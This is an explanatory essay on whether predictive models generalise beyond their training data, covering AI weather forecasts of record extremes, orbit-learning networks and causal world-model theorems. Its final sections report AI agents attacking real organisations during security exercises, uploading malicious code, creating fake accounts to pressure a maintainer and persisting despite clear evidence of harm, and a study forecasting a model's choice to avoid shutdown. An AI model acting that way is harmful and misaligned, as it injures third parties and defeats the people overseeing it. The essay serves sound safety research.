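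Suppose the best possible forecast on many summer days is 38 °C, actual temperatures follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C.

| Days selected | Average temperature on those days | Average shortfall of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, even though this forecaster knows the probabilities exactly and has no difficulty extrapolating. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Beyond the record* that growing underprediction is not enough to show that a model fails beyond its training data. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so this effect does not make its forecasts less extreme.

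Selecting cases by their outcome creates a more general problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a record every day will look excellent if people check the forecasts only on days when a record is set. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, exceeded the training record. HRES still performed better. This is better evidence for their view, since an ideal forecast of the average outcome would have no bias on cases selected this way.

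The comparison also depends on which data are treated as the truth. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the analyses from which ECMWF starts its forecasts, but only 317,268 were in both. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's analyses, but they also scored versions of two AI models and HRES against the analyses alone.

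Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid. For two-day forecasts of record heat and cold, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against the analyses. For observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models against both references. The case that these AI models underestimate extremes is therefore stronger for wind than for temperature.

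### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts from the same starting point. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 20 percent. Researchers can compare these ensembles with IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble that ECMWF has long run. They score the probabilities on all days, so that false alarms count as well as missed records.

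Wessel and colleagues tested two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's probabilities for record heat scored 24 percent better than those of IFS-ENS, a physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's scored 21 percent better. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in IFS-ENS, compared with 9 to 17 percent for FGN. FGN's advantage was smaller but still clear when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with scores 10 percent better at three days and 19 percent better at three and a half.

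Some of these records may not have exceeded the values in FGN's training data. Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of FGN behind the 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by defining records relative to the years up to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles with IFS-ENS, using ERA5 as the truth. In two-day forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better on heat records and 34 to 41 percent better on cold records. On wind records, three of them scored about 16 to 19 percent better, while a small version of GenCast scored 29 percent worse.

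For heat, FGN's advantage over IFS-ENS grew as the researchers raised the threshold further above the old record, and its score was 61 percent better at the highest threshold. But only 28 cases exceeded that threshold, and on those cases alone FGN's forecasts were 18 percent worse. Its overall score was better because it raised fewer false alarms, while IFS-ENS gave such extreme heat a probability about eight times its actual frequency. For extreme cold, by contrast, FGN did better on the cases that occurred. There were 203 beyond the equivalent threshold, and on them its average error, in the part of the score that covers the extreme range, was about half that of IFS-ENS.

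Avoiding false alarms is useful because people stop heeding warnings that rarely come true, but it is a different skill from recognising an approaching heatwave that has no precedent. A single score may not show which skill a model has.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

Weather that breaks a record in one place may be ordinary in another. In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall over a 100 by 100 km square around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for that area in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi also predicted the storm, but its five-day forecast peaked below 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast the event fairly accurately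 too.

The researchers think GraphCast succeeded through "translocation", their word for learning from similar events in other regions, rather than by extrapolating from weaker storms over Dubai. Its training data included many storms of the same type that had brought at least as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. The team also measured how GraphCast's forecast for Dubai responded to small changes in its input, and found that it depended mostly on nearby conditions but also to some extent on data from around the globe. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Proof would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms, which they considered too expensive.

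They then tested whether GraphCast could extrapolate, using the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023. Each brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, and the training data included one with 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. A model can therefore do badly on an event within its worldwide training range, even if it does well on one that is unprecedented in its region.

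Rarity only partly explains the low forecasts. One day ahead, FuXi predicted 44 mm for Dubai, well above the local training maximum, so a fixed limit on its output can't explain its low five-day forecast. Sun and colleagues blame smoothing. If a model predicts heavy rain 50 km from where it falls, the usual score penalises it twice, once for the rain that did not come and once for the rain it missed. Training therefore favours predicting moderate rain over a wide area, especially in longer forecasts, where the location is less certain.

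### Tropical cyclones in 2025 and 2026

The newest models predict cyclone paths very well. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and scored how much probability lay at the storm's actual position. Of the 41 storms from 2025 that had enough usable forecasts to score, FGN outperformed IFS-ENS on about 90 percent, and GenCast outperformed it on 78 percent.

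Both AI models still tended to underestimate the strongest winds in short and medium-length forecasts, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. But the AI models reproduced the usual relation between strong wind and low pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. This is a looser requirement than the balance equation that FourCastNet's forecasts violated, so the newer models may still violate that equation.

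Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in daily use through early September 2026, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than any other publicly available model, and better than the human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, writes that conventional models at first forecast a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model gives up to an extra day of warning.

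### Why the results are compatible

These successes are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. FourCastNet could predict the paths of Category 5 storms without any strong storms in its training data because large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and those winds are not rare even when the storm is. A storm's strength depends on processes close to its centre, which are harder to learn from ERA5. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and also found that AI models are usually better at predicting cyclone paths, while physics-based models are usually better at predicting intensity.

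The models may underestimate storm intensity partly because of their training data. ERA5 underestimates the highest winds in cyclones, so a model that matched it perfectly would too. Developers trained FGN and GenCast further on ECMWF's more detailed analyses, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that the intensity of the models' storms stayed closer to ERA5. Their comparison cannot show whether the earlier training on ERA5 caused this.

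Leaving small, fast motions out of the record may even help networks predict large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere. Networks trained on every variable at every time step made errors about seven times as large as those of networks trained only on the slow, large-scale variables at wider intervals. The researchers think the networks trained on less data learned the typical effect of the small motions without tracking them, and so avoided the rapid growth of small errors. If this carries over to the real atmosphere, the same omission could make storm paths easier to predict but peak winds harder to predict.

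The newest models also had intense storms in their training data. FGN trained on decades of weather that included Category 5 cyclones, so it is comparable to the experiment's FourCastNet trained on the full data, which also forecast such storms fairly well. Isaias was a Category 2 storm, a kind common in the record. An excellent forecast of its landfall is strong evidence of how well a model forecasts the storms people usually face, but very little evidence of how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any in the record.

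### Tests still to be done on the newest models

Nobody appears to have repeated the deletion experiment on FGN or GenCast, although Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind. Repeating it would show whether an ensemble trained without strong storms gives them a small probability or, like the reduced FourCastNet, none at all. A small probability would give forecasters some warning, but without it they couldn't tell whether a confident forecast of a moderate storm was right or badly wrong.

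Tests of ensembles on record-breaking events cover mainly temperature and wind in a single year. Wessel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether AI models can forecast cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, and such events may be too rare to test statistically. Messori and colleagues add that most published studies of ensembles on extremes come from the models' developers and do not examine record-breaking events systematically. Their review left out preprints, such as those by Wessel and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues, which partly fill that gap for heat and cold.

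Most of these records were also only local. A record July temperature in Brussels may be normal for an afternoon in Madrid, so a model trained on data from Madrid may be able to predict it without extrapolating. A storm or heatwave beyond anything of its type in the worldwide training data would be a harder test. Such an event may not occur for decades, so to test models sooner, researchers will have to remove known extremes from the training data or simulate stronger ones with physics-based models.

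## Whether accurate prediction uncovers the underlying cause

Accurate forecasts do not prove that a model has learned the mechanism behind what it predicts. FourCastNet forecast strong cyclones fairly well even though the storms it predicted violated a law of physics. A forecast that keeps failing in the same way can sometimes lead people to a hidden cause. In the nineteenth century, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice inferred an unseen planet from small errors in the predicted path of a known one, but only the first of these planets existed.

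### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity and the pull of the known planets. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote Le Verrier's list of proposed explanations, which included resistance from a thin substance filling space, a large moon, an unknown planet, and a law of gravity that no longer held exactly so far from the Sun. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, notes that Le Verrier considered changing the law a last resort. He assumed another planet existed and worked backwards from the errors to its mass and position. In September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune from Berlin, within one degree of the predicted place.

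Astronomers also could not fully explain Mercury's orbit. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves forward by 5,599.7 arcseconds a century as seen from Earth (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The slow turning of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for 531.5, which leaves about 43 unexplained. Le Verrier, whose own figure was 38, proposed in 1859 that a planet inside Mercury's orbit caused the discrepancy. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but none of the reported sightings was confirmed. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times Mercury's mass to cause all of the unexplained drift, and people could then have seen it since antiquity.

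Other astronomers tried changing the law of gravity. In Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. Asaph Hall found that raising the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would explain Mercury's drift, but Berche and Medina note that this spoiled the predictions for other planets. Hall's law turns every orbit by about 0.1 arcseconds per revolution, whatever its size, so the Earth's perihelion would move an extra 10 arcseconds a century. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) gives the Earth only about 4, because its effect weakens with distance from the Sun. It gives Mercury 43, and Einstein did not have to adjust any number to get it.

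The errors in the predicted orbits of Uranus and Mercury showed that something was missing, but not whether it was a planet or a better law. Astronomers settled the question for Uranus by observing Neptune through a telescope. General relativity later explained Mercury's orbit, but nobody had conceived of it in 1859, so Le Verrier could not have considered it. Cosmologists now face a similar choice. Berche and Medina compare dark matter to an unseen planet and dark energy to a change in the law of gravity.

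A missing cause may also produce errors too small to notice. Le Verrier's 1843 theory of Mercury, like every theory of the time, left out relativity. Yet when Mercury crossed the Sun in May 1845, his prediction of when it would be fully inside the Sun's edge was only 18 seconds off, according to Laskar. The standard tables from Berlin were 77 seconds off.

### A network trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler discovered in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet, proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance r:

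$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's explanation of them. They looked for a world model, an internal representation of the states and mechanisms that produce the observations.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The network received the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals and predicted the next positions. The masses and forces were hidden causes, since the data contained only positions. On solar systems held out from training, the predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

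To look for a world model, the researchers developed a test called an inductive bias probe. For the orbits, it works as follows:

1. Choose the world model to test for. Newton's mechanics reduces each sequence of positions to a state, consisting of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each set, a different simple formula computes the labels from the state.
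3. Train a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. Have every copy label the same new sequences.
5. Check whether the copies tend to give similar labels to sequences with similar states, and different labels to sequences with different states.
6. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the states directly.

Many possible formulas fit a hundred examples, so the probe tests how the network generalizes from them, not whether its new labels are correct. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that any learner needs some bias to generalize, and a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should be biased towards formulas based on the state. This network lacked that bias, often giving similar labels to orbits in very different states and different labels to orbits in similar states.

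The researchers also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state x leads to is simply the board φ(x) after a sequence of moves x. If m(x) is the label that a retrained copy gives to x, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(m(x)=m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(m(x)=m(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

The first metric measures whether the network treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and the second measures whether it tells different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 0 means no information about the board and 1 is perfect. A transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first and 0.62 on the second, although its top prediction for the next move was legal about 90 percent of the time. The same network without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

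When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that good prediction is not enough because training to predict the next move does not reward a network for tracking details of the board that do not affect which moves are legal.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested directly whether the orbit network could learn about force. They trained it further on the true force vectors for 1 percent of the observations in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. Next they trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a search program to find the formula that best matched its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems.

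| Sample | Formula that best matched the network's forces |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\frac{r}{1+m_2r}\left(1.45+\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas do not include distance. They are probably not laws that the network computes, since a search program can return nonsense when it has to fit bad predictions. But the same program recovered Newton's law in every sample when it fit the predictions of an oracle that received the true states, so the network's predictions were at fault.

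One possible objection is that the task was impossible, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so no learner could work out the mass, or the force, from the path alone. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network the true force at two moments in each test system, after which only the distance changed. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose movements reveal the masses. This network also did badly on the probe, and the formula that best fit its forces was m₁/eʳ.

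### Changing the network's assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the network, and they made three changes to that setup.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given the original network a separate code for each bin instead of numeric coordinates. The codes started out random, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal map, which makes distances, and so forces, hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

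The network predicts a long path by using its own predictions as inputs. With continuous coordinates, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. With the sun at the origin, Newton's laws give approximately

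$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)-GM\,(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{\mathbf r(t)}{|\mathbf r(t)|^3}$$

where M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network that knows M therefore needs only two positions. With a hundred, it can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and extend it.

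The researchers tested which method each network used by checking how well a linear formula could read various quantities from its internal activity.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short window represented Newton's forces almost exactly, and the one with a long window represented Kepler's ellipses. The long window also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

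### Did the network discover the force?

The short-window network learned a representation of the force from positions alone, without being given the rule that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A general-purpose network can therefore learn about a cause missing from its data. Its built-in assumption that the near future depends only on the recent past is much less specific than a law of gravity. Earlier methods built in more assumptions. In a 2023 study cited by Vafa and colleagues, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

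Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's equations need two positions. They also knew to look for force inside the network, and they acknowledge that their method works only for someone who knows what to look for. Reading a quantity from a network's activity also does not prove that the network uses it. The researchers speculate that a network with Newton's mechanics would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

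Their simulated data also made the task easier because every sun had the same mass, whereas in Vafa and colleagues' data the masses varied from half to five times that of our Sun. A heavier sun bends a planet's path more, and it takes at least three positions to see any bending. With suns of different masses, a window of two positions would therefore lack the information needed to predict the next one. The experiment shows that a network can find a hidden force when people supply a suitable assumption, but it doesn't show how to choose that assumption for a process nobody understands yet.

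### When success requires a causal model

Instead of looking inside a network, one can ask what any system must have learned if it performs well in many different conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. A utility U measures how good the result is. The agent's regret is the average utility it loses by following its own policy π instead of the best possible policy π*:

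$$\delta=\mathbb E^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb E^{\pi}[U]$$

If each right choice is worth one point, and the best policy makes the right choice on 80 days out of 100 while the agent's policy does so on 77, the agent's regret is 0.03 points a day.

The theorem concerns agents whose regret stays below some limit after each of a large set of interventions on the environment. For almost all the decision problems it covers, such an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact when regret is zero. When regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

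The proof works by finding the conditions under which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent in a simulated world takes an umbrella only when rain is more likely than not. The experimenter wants to know what probability p of rain the agent's decisions imply if someone sets the air pressure to "low". The experimenter tells the agent that the simulation will force rain with probability q and will otherwise set the pressure to low. The total probability of rain is then q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts taking its umbrella when q reaches 0.2,

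$$0.2+0.8\,p=0.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.375$$

If the agent makes the best decision every time, 37.5 percent must be the true probability. The proof combines many such questions to reconstruct the whole model, including causes that the agent cannot observe.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must do well after every intervention that changes a variable independently of the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It must also know which intervention has taken place. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the last assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which proves a similar result for agents whose actions change their surroundings, such as a factory robot.

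The theorem does not imply that an agent trained in one setting has learned a causal model, however well it performs there. The pneumonia models accurately predicted deaths among asthmatic patients who received the usual care. To satisfy the theorem's conditions, a model would also have to support good decisions about patients who did not receive that care.

The theorem also does not show that training can produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. The causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations never determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions. For example, an agent trained only on the school's tutoring records would forecast the same pass rate under compulsory tutoring whether the true rate was 80 percent (model A) or 50 percent (model B), so it would be wrong by at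 least 15 percentage points in one of the two cases.

### New goals and hidden conditions

An agent may also face new goals in a familiar environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve many goals with several steps must have learned how its actions change the environment. Suppose the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and always achieves them with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability (here δ is a failure rate). Someone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

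$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent that handles 51-step goals perfectly, the error is at most 0.1 when P is one half. When P is one in 1,000, the error can reach about 0.006, which is six times P. The theorem therefore does not require even a very capable agent to know about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any world model.

This theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change and that the agent sees the environment's whole state, which excludes hidden causes. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. For example, if a switch turns on a lamp and a heater at the same moment, an agent can use it to get light or heat without knowing whether the lamp's current also powers the heater. The agent needs to know this only if someone disconnects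 the lamp.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that if two hidden conditions require different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes the two conditions. They illustrate this with a simple game in which an agent walks down a corridor to a fork and has to reach either the upper or the lower exit. In half the games, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, but nothing in the corridor reveals this.

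| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| With memory, three versions | 75–88% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |

Choosing a direction at random would have succeeded half the time, but the agent without memory often wandered around the fork until time ran out. The researchers tried to tell from the agents' memories whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the researchers did no better than guessing. After it had tried a direction and come back, they were right at least 97 percent of the time. The agents had to act to discover the hidden condition, and they could recover from a wrong turn. They had trained with both sets of controls, so the experiment does not show how they would handle a third.

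### What decides whether prediction reveals the cause

A cause that never varies in the data leaves no evidence of its effect. Varied data can help even when the outcomes are missing. Richens and Everitt consider a learner that has labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled ones from another. Suppose an outside change makes a disease more common in the second setting. If the disease causes a symptom, the symptom will become more common too, but if the symptom causes the disease, it will not. The learner can tell the two apart without new diagnoses, provided it knows that the change acted on the disease. Astronomers could not move a planet, but they could rule out Hall's law by comparing planets at different distances from the Sun.

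Interventions provide variation that ordinary observation may never produce, but a few may not be enough. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tested this in simulated worlds with several agents. Interventions in the training data helped models predict what would happen with more agents. But when the models had only correlated, low-level sensor readings and a few interventions, learning a robust causal representation was "practically intractable".

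In the same experiments, giving models the true causal graph helped them predict unfamiliar situations when part of the world was hidden or its layout changed. When the whole world was visible and the models had matching data, those given the graph predicted no better than those without it.

Vafa and colleagues' network was trained on varied data, with suns of many masses, but still did not learn Newton's mechanics. Besides varied data, it needed a suitable inductive bias, and ordinary testing may favour the wrong one. A developer who compared Liu and colleagues' networks by prediction error would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses.

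## Language models, robotaxis and agents in situations missing from their tests

Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions a day. A test set that closely resembles ordinary use can still be too small to reveal a rare behaviour. It can also lack whole situations, such as a citywide power cut, and adding more of the usual queries would not supply them.

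### Small tests and large deployments

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in a million queries, at random. The chance that 10,000 tests include no such answer is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99$$

A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses would give about 1,000 in a billion uses. Its developer would need about three million tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a dangerous answer show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 dangerous answers in a billion uses.

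*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information out of a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that looks harmless when tried once might still produce harmful instructions once in 1,000 tries. The researchers call the share of harmful outputs the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by repeating the query many times, or calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

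The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extends their pattern with extreme value theory, as engineers do with floods. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability of Q(n) or more, the method assumes that for large n

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

and estimates C and k from those ten queries. In the following invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

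| Share of queries | Elicitation probability they reach |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 queries would be unlikely to reveal the behaviour, but someone who tried 100,000 different queries could expect to find one that produces it about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Forecasts that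 are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they reassure the developer. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

The method also worked for a different kind of behaviour. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions giving a model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability that it would choose such an option were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and 14 points on questions where the probability had stayed below one half throughout the test.

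The experiments extended forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the pattern to continue that far, but checking it would have been too expensive. They also assume that queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Their method therefore addresses the small size of a test, but it can't forecast what a model will do in kinds of situations that the test left out.

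### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers at once. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for traffic lights that lose power. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its vehicles treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this larger outage, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark lights in a day, and requests came in faster than Waymo could answer them. Vehicles waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

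Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two, so few vehicles have to wait. During a power cut they receive 15 a minute, and the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 vehicles are waiting and a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue. A test with four times the normal number of requests would not have revealed the problem.

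Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular vehicles first. That may be difficult for an operator whose system treats each vehicle as independent.

The power cut was a common cause, like the bad year that made 54 of 100 loans default. Waymo's vehicles had encountered dark traffic lights before, and a single vehicle usually managed well. But the company had never had a day when a third of the city lost power and many vehicles needed help at once. Repeatedly testing single vehicles at dark lights could not have shown what would happen to the queue for help.

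Waymo responded by adding the common cause, regional outages, to the data its vehicles use, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help in the next power cut, but it would not help if something else, such as a flood, made the whole fleet ask for confirmation at once. Waymo openly acknowledges the backlog but does not report how many vehicles were stuck or for how long, so readers cannot work out the failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

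### Simulated targets that were real

A driverless car can detect that a traffic light is dark, but an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer) may have no equally clear sign of whether it is working in a simulation or on real systems. This matters because a command that is harmless in a simulation can be a crime when run on real systems.

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a paper on four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the released versions' safeguards against cyberattacks.

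In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of the simulation, which suggested that they had attacked real targets because they did not know the targets were real. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models were also reckless in pursuing their task.

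The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during an exercise. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the task. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the exercise, so the information was available and the model could interpret it. The researchers also restarted the exercise from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

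Missing information explains more of what Claude Opus 4.7 did. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared its name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later recognised the mistake and stopped, but it continued in most replays.

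These incidents were rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, which involved six runs. But in a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The behaviour had been rare because the conditions that led to it seldom occurred. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It could not have arrived at that combination by extrapolating from its earlier tests, the method Jones and colleagues use.

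### Replaying an incident with the missing fact added

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar incident in July 2026. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm followed. The internet connection was deliberate in this case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

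Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulated environment with no internet connection. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed such an attack.

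After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would do harm and was not allowed. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

If missing information fully explained the attacks, supplying it should have reduced them. The replay supplied it, and the model then answered a direct question correctly but did not change its actions during the task. The model can't simply have ignored the summary, because its answers depended on it and an explicit prohibition in the same summary prevented most attacks.

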